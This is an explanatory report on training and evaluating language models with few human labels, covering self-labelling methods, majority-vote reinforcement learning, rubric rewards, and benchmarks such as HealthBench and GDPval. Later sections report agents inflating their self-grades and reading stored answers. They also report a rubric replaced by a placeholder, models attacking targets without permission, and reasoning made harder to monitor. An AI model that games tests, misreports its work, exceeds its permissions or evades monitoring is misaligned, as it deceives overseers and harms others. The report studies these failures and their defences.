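Training a model without human labels can only work if the objection from pretraining is at least partly right, and the base model has already learned the right concept, so that labels only have to pick it out from the others. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which tries to find that concept by searching for labels that fit together.

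### Labels that predict one another

ICM turns every task into a list of claims to mark true or false, such as "this solution is correct" or "response A is more helpful and harmless than response B". It gives a whole set of labels, D, the score

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures how well the labels predict one another. For each label, the program hides it, shows the model all the other labelled claims, and takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. P(D) is the sum of these logarithms. I(D) counts contradictions, such as marking both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The weight α usually starts at 50.

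Without the second term, marking every claim true could score very well, since each label would be easy to guess from the rest.

The paper illustrates the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

There are 16 ways to label the four claims true or false, but only four avoid contradiction. Two of those are mixtures. In one, honesty beats lying but hacking the tests beats writing correct code, and in the other, lying beats honesty but correct code beats hacking. Neither half of a mixture helps the model predict the other, so both mixtures score low. The remaining two are false, true, false, true, in which honesty beats lying and correct code beats hacking, and its reverse. They are equally consistent,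 but the model finds the reverse less likely because it has learned what "harmless" means, so the final choice depends on a word that a person picked.

With 2,000 claims there are far too many possible sets to try them all, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Label about eight claims at random and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another claim, strongly favouring unlabelled ones that have a logical link to those already labelled.
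3. Give it whichever label the model finds more likely, given the labels so far.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent way of labelling the two claims and keep the one with the best score.
5. Keep the new set if the score has risen. If it has fallen by Δ, keep it anyway with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on.

Steps 2 to 5 then repeat. Step 5 helps the search escape from a bad start. A change that lowers the score by 5 points has a 61% chance of being kept at first, but only about 2% after a thousand steps. The search can also correct early mistakes, because claims that already have a label can come up again.

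Step 4 matters because the score penalizes contradictions only weakly. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, so a contradiction lowers the score by two points. At α = 50, a 4% fall in the probability of one label lowers it just as much.

### How well the labels worked

Wen and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 models with four tasks. In three of them, the models judged whether a solution to a school maths problem was right (GSM8K), whether an answer about a common misconception was true (TruthfulQA), and which of two responses was more helpful and harmless (Alpaca). The fourth task was to guess which of two blog posts a man had written.

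| Task | With ICM's labels | With reference labels | With GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% |

The reference labels are the benchmark's correct answers, except on Alpaca, where they came from crowdworkers. There, the model that labelled its own data with ICM beat the model trained on crowdworkers' labels by 2.5 points, or about 23 of the 933 test comparisons. But people also defined the correct answers in the Alpaca test, by a majority vote of four labellers, whereas each training label came from one person. So the ICM model was better at predicting what most people prefer than the model that had learned from individuals.

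The blog task shows how human labels can limit a model's accuracy. Five people hired to do the task were right only 60% of the time, and a model trained on their labels also learns their mistakes.

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, a 2026 follow-up by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, makes these results look less remarkable, because much simpler methods also worked well on the same tasks. Showing the model a couple of examples with random labels closed 53 to 93% of the gap between an unaided model and one that saw many correct labels, presumably because the examples made the task and its format clear. A simple loop, followed by fine-tuning, closed 91 to 99% of the gap. In each round, the model labelled some claims, the program fixed the contradictions, and those labels became the examples for the next round.

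These results came from about 2,000 training examples. With about 30,000, correct labels added roughly ten points of accuracy, while the self-labelling methods mostly gained nothing and sometimes fell to 50–55% accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that the model learns something new from the larger dataset instead of just drawing on what it already knows. They didn't test ICM itself at that size.

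They also had trouble reproducing ICM. When they ran the published code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to 46% before the program had finished 256 claims. On TruthfulQA, they found that the consistency rule leaked the correct labels by using them to decide which answers had to match. If the model correctly labelled one plainly false answer, the rule could then reveal the right labels for the other answers to that question. At least on that benchmark, the method still relied partly on human labels.

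In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of why such methods work. They show that ICM, repeated self-labelling and debate all search, at least roughly, for the set of answers to which the pretrained model assigns the highest probability as a whole. They prove that using this probability to choose between possible sets of answers gives the best worst-case guarantee when the model's probabilities are close to those of the process that generates the true answers. The supervision comes from the pretraining text, so these methods work well only where that text is a reliable guide.

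### An assistant trained on its own preferences

Wen and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, then tried the method on a frontier model. They took 5,000 pairs of responses and had the base version of Claude 4 Sonnet label the claim "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B" as true or false for each pair. Production examples were too long to fit into one prompt, so the researchers used a variant of ICM that splits the data into parts and relabels each part with a model trained on the labels for the others.

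The labels were used to train a reward model, which was used to train an assistant over 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. A second assistant had the same training, except that its reward model used production-grade human labels. The two got about the same average score, but the one without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code.

Human labels did have an advantage in training the reward models themselves. On RewardBench, a public test, the Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained on 5,000 human-labelled pairs was more accurate on average than the one trained on 5,000 self-labelled pairs. It reached 66% on two difficult parts of the test, where most of the others were close to chance. But when human labels were scarce, a reward model trained on 5,000 self-labelled pairs beat one trained on 512 human labels by 6%.

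The comparison of the assistants has a weakness, however, because another reward model, the production one for Claude 4 Opus, scored their responses, and Wen and colleagues don't say what it was trained on. If it was trained on human comparisons, the test still relied on human labels. If it was trained mainly on AI feedback, it may have shared some of the base model's biases and given higher scores to the assistant trained on them. A blind comparison by people would have helped to distinguish these possibilities. As it stands, the experiment shows that a model can get near the standard of an in-house judge without new preference labels, which would still save a developer a lot of money.

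### Poems about the sun

In the same paper, the researchers also designed a test for ICM to fail. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun, and they always counted that poem as the better one. They then ran ICM with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, telling the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing.

More searching could not have uncovered the preference, because it wasn't in the poems or the instructions, and nothing in pretraining links a poem's quality to the sun. Only the researchers knew it, and labels are one way to convey it to the model.

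An instruction is another. "Prefer poems that mention the sun" would have fixed the problem in one sentence. But suppose the researchers liked these poems without having noticed why. Then they couldn't have written the sentence, and their choices would be the only evidence. It might not take many. Each comparison carries at most one bit of information, so ten well-chosen ones could in principle pick out one rule from about a thousand equally plausible ones. (Real labellers are noisier than that, and real preferences are messier than one rule.)

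Human labels add most where a developer wants something that the pretraining text wouldn't suggest and that nobody has managed to write down. A base model has probably learned from that text that a reply about low ferritin shouldn't frighten people. It can't have learned that one particular clinic wants its assistant never to mention doses, but the clinic can state that rule. The clinic may find it much harder to define how blunt is too blunt, and a few hundred human comparisons of replies could help with that.

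The sun test doesn't show how common such preferences are. Many things people want from an assistant are ordinary enough that the written record covers them well.

### When another pattern is more obvious

The poem test failed because nothing pointed the model to the sun. A base model's labels may also track something else even when the model has learned the concept people are asking for. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduced datasets to test when this happens. It tested repeated self-labelling, which takes less compute than ICM and had produced labels of similar accuracy. It also tested several probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations instead of its written output.

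In one experiment the model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem. The researchers added a distraction that had nothing to do with which was correct:

- A sentence reporting that a professor believed one of the two answers cut the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points.
- Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than five points.
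- Putting one solution into the past or future tense usually changed it by less than two.

Natural distractions were worse. When the prompt asked whether a political statement was factually correct, all but one group of methods produced labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. The methods did not have this problem when the prompt asked about political leaning. A model can make this mistake on every item and still get an excellent coherence score, because political leaning is a coherent concept. A colleague might challenge a human labeller who made the same mistake.

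Another test used unbalanced data, which is normal in safety work because most examples are harmless. The model had to tell safe sequences of ten computer commands from sequences that downloaded and ran a dummy malware file. Canavan and colleagues measured how often a method would rank a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from those unlabelled examples scored above 0.75.

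They also mixed maths solutions with political claims that have no correct answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics. To measure this, they calculated the share of the variation in all the scores that came from the maths. The share is 50% if a method's scores vary as much for the political claims as for the maths, and close to 100% if it stays neutral on politics. None of the methods they tested reached 60%, even though some were good at the maths. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, adds that repeated self-labelling ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

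No remedy worked reliably. Combining many probes, in the hope that some had found the right concept, helped in some cases. On the political statements, only ensembles of one type followed factual accuracy. The same method failed on a similar task with online comments, where toxicity obscured sexual explicitness.

The models were fairly small by today's standards (8 and 70 billion parameters) and answered without step-by-step reasoning, so the exact figures may not carry over to a frontier model. The failure would probably still be hard to detect, though. In these tests, the researchers could see that a method was tracking politics instead of facts because they had correct labels. Without labels, the output would look the same whether or not the method had worked.

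### Easy problems and weak teachers

The method that did well on the malicious commands was a probe trained with correct labels on a much easier task, statements about which of two numbers is larger. It scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model, and unbalanced data couldn't hurt it because it never used that data. In this approach, called easy-to-hard generalisation, people label the problems they can judge, and the developer hopes that the model applies the same concept to problems people can't judge.

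Training on easy examples uses human labels efficiently, since easy labels are the quickest to collect and the least likely to be wrong. But an easy dataset may not distinguish the intended concept from a similar one. If every easy example is true and also sounds authoritative, the model could learn either property. The probe that did so well with the larger model scored only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one, below the 0.75 that an unsupervised probe could reach on balanced data. Political leaning also misled it, as it did most of the others.

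In weak-to-strong generalisation, the labels cover the hard task itself but come from a weaker judge. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small model to stand in for people and GPT-4 as the student. They measured the share of the gap that the student recovered:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

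If the teacher is right 60% of the time and correct labels would have taken the student to 90%, a student that reaches 75% has recovered half of the gap. With a GPT-2-level teacher, GPT-4 recovered about half of the gap on standard language tasks, and close to 80% when the training encouraged confident answers even where they differed from the teacher's. But ordinary training recovered only about 10% on predicting people's preferences between ChatGPT answers, the task that most resembles the labelling discussed in this report.

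A student model can outperform the teacher model that labelled its training data because it learns from the labels what the task is and already has much of the knowledge needed to do it. This helps with random errors in the labels, but a capable student can still learn the consistent ones.

Weak supervision may still be better than none. In *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows* (2026), AI agents that graded their own work mostly gave themselves scores of 4 or 5, even when they had failed. An evaluator that used weak-to-strong generalisation was better at telling failure from success.

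### Training on the model's own votes

For problems with a definite answer, a developer can choose labels by vote instead of searching for coherent ones. The model attempts a problem several times, the most common answer becomes the label, and reinforcement learning rewards the attempts that gave it. Other methods reward the model for being confident. These "label-free" methods attracted much interest in 2025 because early results were often nearly as good as those from training on correct answers.

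He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what voting does to a single problem. Let p be the probability that the model gives its most common answer. If each update went all the way to the best policy under a drift penalty of strength β, the new probability would be

p × exp(1/β) / (p × exp(1/β) + 1 − p)

Suppose the most common answer is wrong and appears in 40% of attempts. At β = 1, three such updates would raise its share to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction. Training on votes makes the model's most common answer more frequent, which helps if that answer is right.

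Experiments by He and colleagues mostly support this. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 25 maths problems one at a time, rewarding confidence. Training changed whether its main answer was correct in only three cases. When they trained it on about 17,000 problems, voting at first matched or beat training on correct answers. The model's answers then became more consistent but less accurate. They tuned the settings of five methods, and nearly every version eventually got worse. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

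Rewards based on the model's confidence failed in other ways. One multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, which favoured very short answers because every extra token lowers the product. Others averaged the model's uncertainty over the tokens, and the model learned to lower the average by repeating itself.

### Why more problems can make it worse

In another experiment, training by majority vote was stable for all 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more, although one would expect more data to help. The number of wrong votes alone can't explain this, because in one run with 32 problems, nearly all the majority answers were wrong from the start and the model still improved on other maths tests.

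Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation. Some of a model's parameters mainly affect one problem, while others shift its answers to all of them, for instance towards a favourite number. With N problems, the parameters for any one problem get 1/N of the training signal, but the shared ones get a push from every problem. The more problems there are, the longer the model takes to make up its mind about each, and the longer a small shared bias has to grow. In a simplified model with two possible answers, collapse sets in above roughly

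N = ln(1/δ) / (λ² × G)

Here δ is the small random imbalance that starts the process, and λ is the strength of the shared influence. G is larger when the model is less sure of its answers. Halving λ allows about four times as many problems. With three votes per problem, a shared bias grows while the model gives each answer between 21% and 79% of the time, and shrinks when the model is more certain than that.

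Ding then trained a small Transformer (the type of network behind language models) to compare sums of digits. A version built without the shared influence never collapsed, and restoring it brought the collapse back. Predicting collapse from measurements of the network before training was harder. The predictions were on the right side of 50% in 71% of cases, and they usually underestimated the risk of collapse. A reward for keeping the two answers balanced stopped the network from giving the same answer to everything, but the network learned some other pattern unrelated to the task, and its accuracy still fell to chance.

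### Can the collapse be avoided?

Two later papers report no collapse. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, still reward each attempt by how many others reached the same answer, but exclude the final answer's tokens from the update. Training can then change only the reasoning and the formatting, so the model can't raise its reward just by learning to write a popular answer. Averaged over nine tests, this recovered 91 to 97% of the improvement from training on correct answers, depending on the model. Ordinary voting recovered 75 to 83%, even though the researchers used its best checkpoint from before the collapse. *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (2026) reports steady improvement with a different form of voting.

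So He and colleagues were probably too pessimistic in calling collapse inevitable for rewards that come from the model itself. But a stable curve only shows that training didn't collapse during that run, and their own best settings looked fine for hundreds of steps before collapsing. A stable run can also still reward a wrong answer if most of the model's samples agree on it.

Some correct labels can do that. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that voting stayed stable when they removed every problem on which the vote was wrong. This requires an answer key, so they looked for the problems where a correct label would help most. Suppose five of eight attempts agree on a wrong answer. If the other three are right, the correct label reverses the whole update, rewarding those three instead of the five. If the other three are wrong too, the label only cancels the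 update, because there is no correct attempt to reward. By their measure, the label helps exactly twice as much in the first case.

The method trains two small classifiers to estimate which votes are reliable and which wrong ones are worth correcting. It then buys answers for 20% of the problems and drops the problems whose votes seem unreliable but not worth correcting. This beat training on votes alone and closed much of the gap to training with every answer. In a preliminary test, spending a limited labelling budget on randomly chosen problems did not prevent collapse.

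All this work needs answers that a program can compare. Ten attempts at a maths problem may give the same number, but ten replies about ferritin will use different words, and the most common wording isn't necessarily the kindest. A model can grade such replies itself, but this reintroduces the AI judge's problem of shared mistakes.

### What people still supply

Even the strictest of these methods started from human-written pretraining text. People also made several other contributions:

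- **The task description.** Someone wrote "more helpful, harmless, and honest", and the Claude experiment would have produced a different assistant if they had written "more entertaining".
- **The principles.** Wen and colleagues suggest combining ICM with Constitutional AI. People would write each principle, and the base model would label which of two responses follows it better.
- **The questions.** In most of these experiments the problems came from existing datasets. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) removes this contribution as well, by having the model write its own.
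- **The choice of when to stop.** A developer who keeps the best checkpoint before a collapse has to know which one was best, and usually finds out from labelled test questions.
- **Checks that the model read the instructions as people meant them.** Wen and colleagues say that their method still needs people for this. The model that sorted statements by politics had a prompt that clearly asked about facts, so a clear instruction isn't enough. Somebody has to look at a sample of the labels and notice what they are tracking.

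## Do automatic tests and rubrics remove the need for people?

Training a model to give its own most common answer reinforces the error when that answer is wrong. Automatic tests largely avoid this problem because they check answers independently of the model, but marking answers is only part of the work.

Suppose a developer wants a model to write a function that flags low ferritin results, and tests whether it returns "low" for a reading of 9 and "normal" for a reading of 80. A function that returns "low" only for a reading of exactly 9 would pass both tests, so somebody has to think of testing 8 too. Somebody also has to make the medical decision of where to set the cut-off (15 and 30 nanograms per millilitre are both in common use). Neither test covers a missing result, so somebody has to decide whether a function that passes is fit for a clinic.

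Even a proof checker, about the strictest automatic test there is, can only confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, not that the statement is the theorem somebody wanted to prove.

### What models now do for themselves

Models have taken over much of the remaining work too. According to Lambert, they write new prompts from a few examples, alter old ones, answer them, filter the answers and draft rubrics. In the 2025 paper *Self-Questioning Language Models*, a model writes its own problems and, for programming, the unit tests as well, while a person supplies only the topic. But if the model misunderstands the topic, its tests will contain the same misunderstanding, and training will reward programs that reproduce the error.

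Models can also supply the reference labels. Wahi's field report *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a benchmark for AI judges of code quality. Senior engineers scored 15 software directories. Wahi then tuned a model until its scores were within 0.3 points of theirs on average, and used it to score 39 more directories. He admits that this treats a model's scores as ground truth, which the rest of his report argues against, but says the alternative was to have no benchmark.

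Lambert says that benchmarks and their ground-truth labels still need people. In Wahi's benchmark, people produced a little over a quarter of the labels, but those labels set the standard for the rest.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

Suppose a physician writes this rubric for the ferritin question:

- 5 points for saying that the body's iron stores are depleted
- 3 points for explaining that the result doesn't show the cause, which a doctor should look for
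- 2 points for naming several common causes
- minus 2 points for telling the user to start high-dose iron without seeing anyone

The last item is a pitfall, a criterion that takes points away. Training then repeats these steps:

1. The policy writes several replies to the prompt.
2. An AI judge marks each criterion as met or not met for each reply.
3. A program adds up the points and divides by the most a reply could earn, which here is 10.
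4. The training algorithm makes the better replies more likely and the worse ones less likely.

A reply that meets the first two criteria and commits the pitfall scores 5 + 3 − 2 = 6 out of 10, so its reward is 0.6.

The effect of that 0.6 depends on the other replies' scores. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, the program takes each reply's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four replies score 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.21. The second reply gets +0.47, so training makes that reply, including its bad advice, more likely. If the other three had all scored 0.8, training would have made it less likely.

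Partial credit is useful when a task is hard. With a pass/fail check, a policy that succeeds 1% of the time will fail all 16 of 16 attempts about 85% of the time. Every attempt then gets the same score, which leaves the algorithm no difference to learn from. A rubric can still score some of those failed attempts higher than others.

The arithmetic also allows trade-offs the physician may not have intended. A reply that meets all three positive criteria and recommends high-dose iron scores 8, the same as a safe reply that names no causes. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, uses thresholds instead, so strong points can't simply make up for weak ones.

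The wording of a rubric also affects the score. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) phrases pitfalls positively, as in "the response avoids misinformation", and counts them in the total. On the ferritin rubric, this would raise the same reply's score from 0.6 to 8/12, or 0.67. It would also give a blank reply 0.17 for avoiding the bad advice.

Gunjal and colleagues point out that a verifiable reward is a rubric with one criterion. Developers can therefore combine the two. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of work on rubrics, describes a study in which training on both verifiable problems and rubric-graded questions worked better than training on either alone. It also describes a study in which researchers used rubrics to penalise faulty steps in mathematical solutions that reached the right answer. A check of the final answer alone would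 have accepted those solutions.

### HealthBench

The best-known set of expert rubrics is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create its 5,000 conversations, which cover 26 specialties and 49 languages. The doctors wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, and GPT-4.1 grades the answers against them.

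Once the criteria exist, other people can reuse them. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) took questions from HealthBench, submitted them to Google and graded 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that appeared above the search results. GPT-4.1 checked the summaries against 41,180 criteria, one at a time. A physician spending a minute on each criterion would have needed nearly 700 hours.

To check whether its grader was reliable, OpenAI had physicians judge model answers against 34 of the more general criteria. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, with both rates ranging from 55 to 75%. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed the 60,896 judgements and found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of items. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so they would often have agreed by chance. With two graders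 on nearly every item, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, comes to only about 0.36.

Rubrics therefore don't guarantee agreement. Experts almost always gave the same verdict in Google DeepMind's MKA test, but its criteria were mostly about specific values and properties. Most of HealthBench's general criteria instead call for a judgement of quality. Singh and colleagues report that MKA's AI grader matched the experts on 96.2% of criteria. Two experts agreed with each other more often, on 99.8%.

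Rewriting the criteria might not reduce disagreement on HealthBench much. Borgohain and Mariathas found that evaluative wording explained only about 1% of the variation in disagreement. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good or bad answers and split on borderline ones. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in a conversation more than doubled the odds of a split, whereas genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. For example, two physicians might disagree about a ferritin reply because they don't know whether the patient has periods, and adding that fact is easier than settling a medical controversy. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation, and most of the variation remains unexplained.

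Scores on the original test rose quickly. In 2025, OpenAI reported 32.0% for GPT-4o and 59.8% for o3. It has since built HealthBench Professional from examples that were difficult for its recent models. About a third of them come from physicians deliberately trying to make a model fail, according to Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results. Physicians who wrote their own answers, with unlimited time and access to the web, scored 43.7%, according to Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that the new model scored 63.4%, compared with 60.9% for Claude Fable 5 and 60.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

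Models now outscore physicians on a test that physicians designed. The models may know more, or they may just cover more of the points on a checklist than a doctor would think to write down. Either way, doctors still supply the standard, because they can recognise a better answer than they would write themselves. Once the best answers have strengths that the rubric writers wouldn't recognise, the score will stop distinguishing between the best models.

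### GDPval

GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, uses comparisons of whole pieces of work instead of checklists. Patwardhan and colleagues chose 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. They collected 1,320 tasks, which received an average of five human reviews each, and released 220 of them. The average task would take a professional seven hours.

The experts compared work without names on it, though Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. They considered style and layout as well as correctness. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy. Anyone writing a rubric would have had to decide in advance how many formatting errors equal one wrong figure. In the comparisons, each expert made that decision individually, which is probably one reason two experts agreed only 71% of the time.

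Patwardhan and colleagues also trained an automatic grader, which agreed with experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement between experts. If guessing would produce 50% agreement, the grader achieved only about three-quarters of the experts' agreement beyond chance. OpenAI did not consider the grader a full substitute for expert comparisons, which it still recommended.

In the original 2025 results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human professional's work 47.6% of the time. By December that year GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* later gave 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

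OpenAI left GDPval out of the results it published with GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own adaptation of the test, rated Astra about 45 Elo points below GPT-5.6 Sol, so Astra would win roughly 44% of comparisons between the two. Astra also took far fewer steps per task. A newer model that is better at mathematics and computer use can evidently be slightly worse at this kind of office work, and a developer might not notice without a test based on real jobs.

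As models' scores rise, human professionals' work becomes too weak a baseline. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest using work from stronger models instead, but someone would still have to choose the winner. Others are adding harder tasks. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) introduces 83 tasks from the data company Snorkel AI, including work in 36 occupations that GDPval lacks, such as bioinformatics and purchasing. By the supplied estimates, the median task takes an expert 4 hours, compared with 2.3 for GDPval's public tasks. Each new task comes with a rubric and an expert's finished work.

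### Who should write the rubric?

Models that can mark answers against a rubric may also be able to write the rubric. Gunjal and colleagues tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts with different kinds of reward, then scoring it on 1,000 other prompts using the physicians' criteria.

| How the AI judge set the reward | Score |
|---|---|
| A rating out of ten, with no other guidance | 23.9% |
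| A rating out of ten, by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rating guided by an AI-written rubric | 32.0% |
| A rating guided by a physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| A rating guided by an AI-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Either a reference answer or an AI-written rubric added about eight points, and using the answer to write the rubric added twelve. The paper treats the reference answer as a stand-in for expert guidance. On that reading, expert involvement was worth about four points, but it made no measurable difference whether a physician or a model turned the guidance into criteria. (The physicians' rubrics came out a point lower, but the same recipe of AI-written rubrics with reference answers scored 37.2% elsewhere in the paper, so a one-point gap means little.)

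Even the four-point difference may not last. The AI-written rubrics in the table came from a small reasoning model, o3-mini. When GPT-4o wrote the rubrics without reference answers, the model trained on them reached 34.2%, close to the physicians' result. Both o3-mini and GPT-4o are now old. A stronger model might need no reference answer for ordinary medical questions, although the experiment can't show this for questions beyond the rubric writer's knowledge.

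The experiment also can't show what would happen without physicians, because physicians wrote the criteria for the final test. If models had written those criteria as well, a model could have scored highly by meeting criteria that no doctor agreed with.

Generic rubrics did worse than ones written for each prompt. In a separate comparison, restricting the rubrics to essential points lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, while removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%. An expert's time may therefore be better spent adding criteria than deciding how many points each deserves.

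Removing the pitfalls made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the AI-written pitfalls were too vague, because predicting how a model will fail often takes human intuition and knowledge of the field. Someone who has read a few hundred of the model's replies would know, for instance, whether it tends to recommend iron tablets too readily. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements*, OpenAI has physicians review ChatGPT's output, identify ways it fails and develop criteria from those failures.

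### Passing the test without doing the job

The function that recognised only the number 9 passed its tests without doing its job. The easiest way to pass a rubric without answering well is often to mention everything. A reply that lists 25 causes of low iron will meet nearly any criterion that asks for a particular cause, but the worried reader will have to work out which ones matter. HealthBench Professional deducts points from long answers for this reason.

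The failures Wahi describes came from systems that reviewed contracts, checked compliance with company policies and assessed code. In these systems, one model repeatedly rewrote another's instructions and kept the version that scored best. In an early prototype, the rewriting model replaced a judge model's entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then produced prose without ratings, so the software recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. Because human scores were mostly near the middle, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the empty rubric as an improvement.

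Other agents found stored copies of the answers and passed every case, although their true success rate was 68%. When a software fault reversed some human reviewers' decisions, the system deleted correct compliance rules to match the corrupted labels. The reviewers had done their job properly, but nobody had checked that their labels were recorded correctly in the dataset.

Tests can also fail good work. Wahi's software accepted a quotation from a contract only if at least half of all the words in the quotation and the reviewer's passage appeared in both. A correct nine-word quotation from a 20-word passage scores 0.45 and fails. Training a model on a check like this would teach it to copy boilerplate.

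These are one engineer's observations on suites of 9 to 100 cases, and the systems changed prompts instead of model weights. But frontier models show related behaviour. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible cybersecurity tasks to see whether they would attack targets without permission. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In a later note to Astra's system card, OpenAI cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

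In the system card, OpenAI also tracks what it calls verbalized metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. Reading a model's reasoning is one of the better ways to catch this, but when OpenAI asked Astra to evade monitoring in tests, its reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

Some defences need no human judgement once they are set up. Wahi runs agents where they can't reach the answers, and lets a failed mechanical check overrule an AI judge's approval, but not the reverse. He also plants cases that no honest agent could pass, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating. But each defence depends on a person having thought of that kind of cheating, usually after seeing it happen.

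### Setting the criteria or approving the verdicts

Developers who want people to keep control of an AI judge often have it propose a verdict, which a person then approves or corrects. This is quick, but the reviewer sees the AI's verdict before forming an opinion. In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Dietz (2026) cites research in which such reviewers went along with AI judgements even when the judgements were wrong, which she calls rubber-stamping.

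Rubber-stamping also makes the records unreliable. Suppose a judge gets 100 of 1,000 verdicts wrong, and a hurried reviewer corrects 30 of them and approves the rest. If the developer treats the reviewed labels as ground truth, the judge appears to be 97% accurate rather than 90%. If the reviewer had approved everything, it would appear to be 100% accurate.

Dietz proposes that people decide what a good answer must contain, and that AI only checks whether an answer contains it. Her prototype shows an expert answers from several systems in random order, without naming the systems. The expert highlights important passages or writes notes, and sorts each point into things an answer must have, should have or should avoid. A model helps only after that, by rewording the point as a clear question and showing which answers would satisfy it. If the question matches too many or too few answers, the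 expert changes the wording.

Anyone can later trace a bad score to a criterion and the person who chose it, and developers can reuse the criteria on new models. But Dietz reports no trial of the prototype, so there is no measurement of whether it produces better judgements than approval does.

The proposal has weaknesses that a trial should look for. Experts who start from AI answers may not notice what all the answers leave out. If none of the replies about ferritin mentions coeliac disease, the physician has nothing to highlight and must remember it unaided. Experts also choose different criteria, as the business graders did when they wrote their own rubrics, so some of the disagreement about verdicts becomes disagreement about which criteria to list.

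Checking whether something is present can itself take judgement. A model can reliably find a statement that iron stores are low, but HealthBench's physicians disagreed on criteria like whether the reply "explains this without alarming the reader". Giving such a criterion to an AI judge lets it make a decision that was supposed to stay with the expert. Wahi tried to improve an AI judge by rewriting its rubric over six rounds, but the gains soon levelled off.

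Dietz's division of work is therefore better where a criterion names something a reader could point to. For tone and overall quality, people still need to judge some whole answers themselves, and they should record their verdict before they see the machine's. This takes longer than clicking "approve", but a developer that can't do it for every answer can do it for a sample.

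## How many human labels does it take to check an AI judge?

A developer can check an AI judge by having people label a sample of the answers it scores. Around 100 labelled answers can show whether the judge is roughly as reliable as an additional human labeller. Measuring a model's success rate to within one percentage point takes thousands of labelled answers, and using the judge may reduce that number by less than half.

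### Marking with the judge's own answers

Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more, so their true scores are 85 and 95. If the judge's answers are used as the answer key, as in Kim and colleagues' study, a model loses a point wherever it differs from the judge, even when the model is right. A therefore scores 95 and B scores 85.

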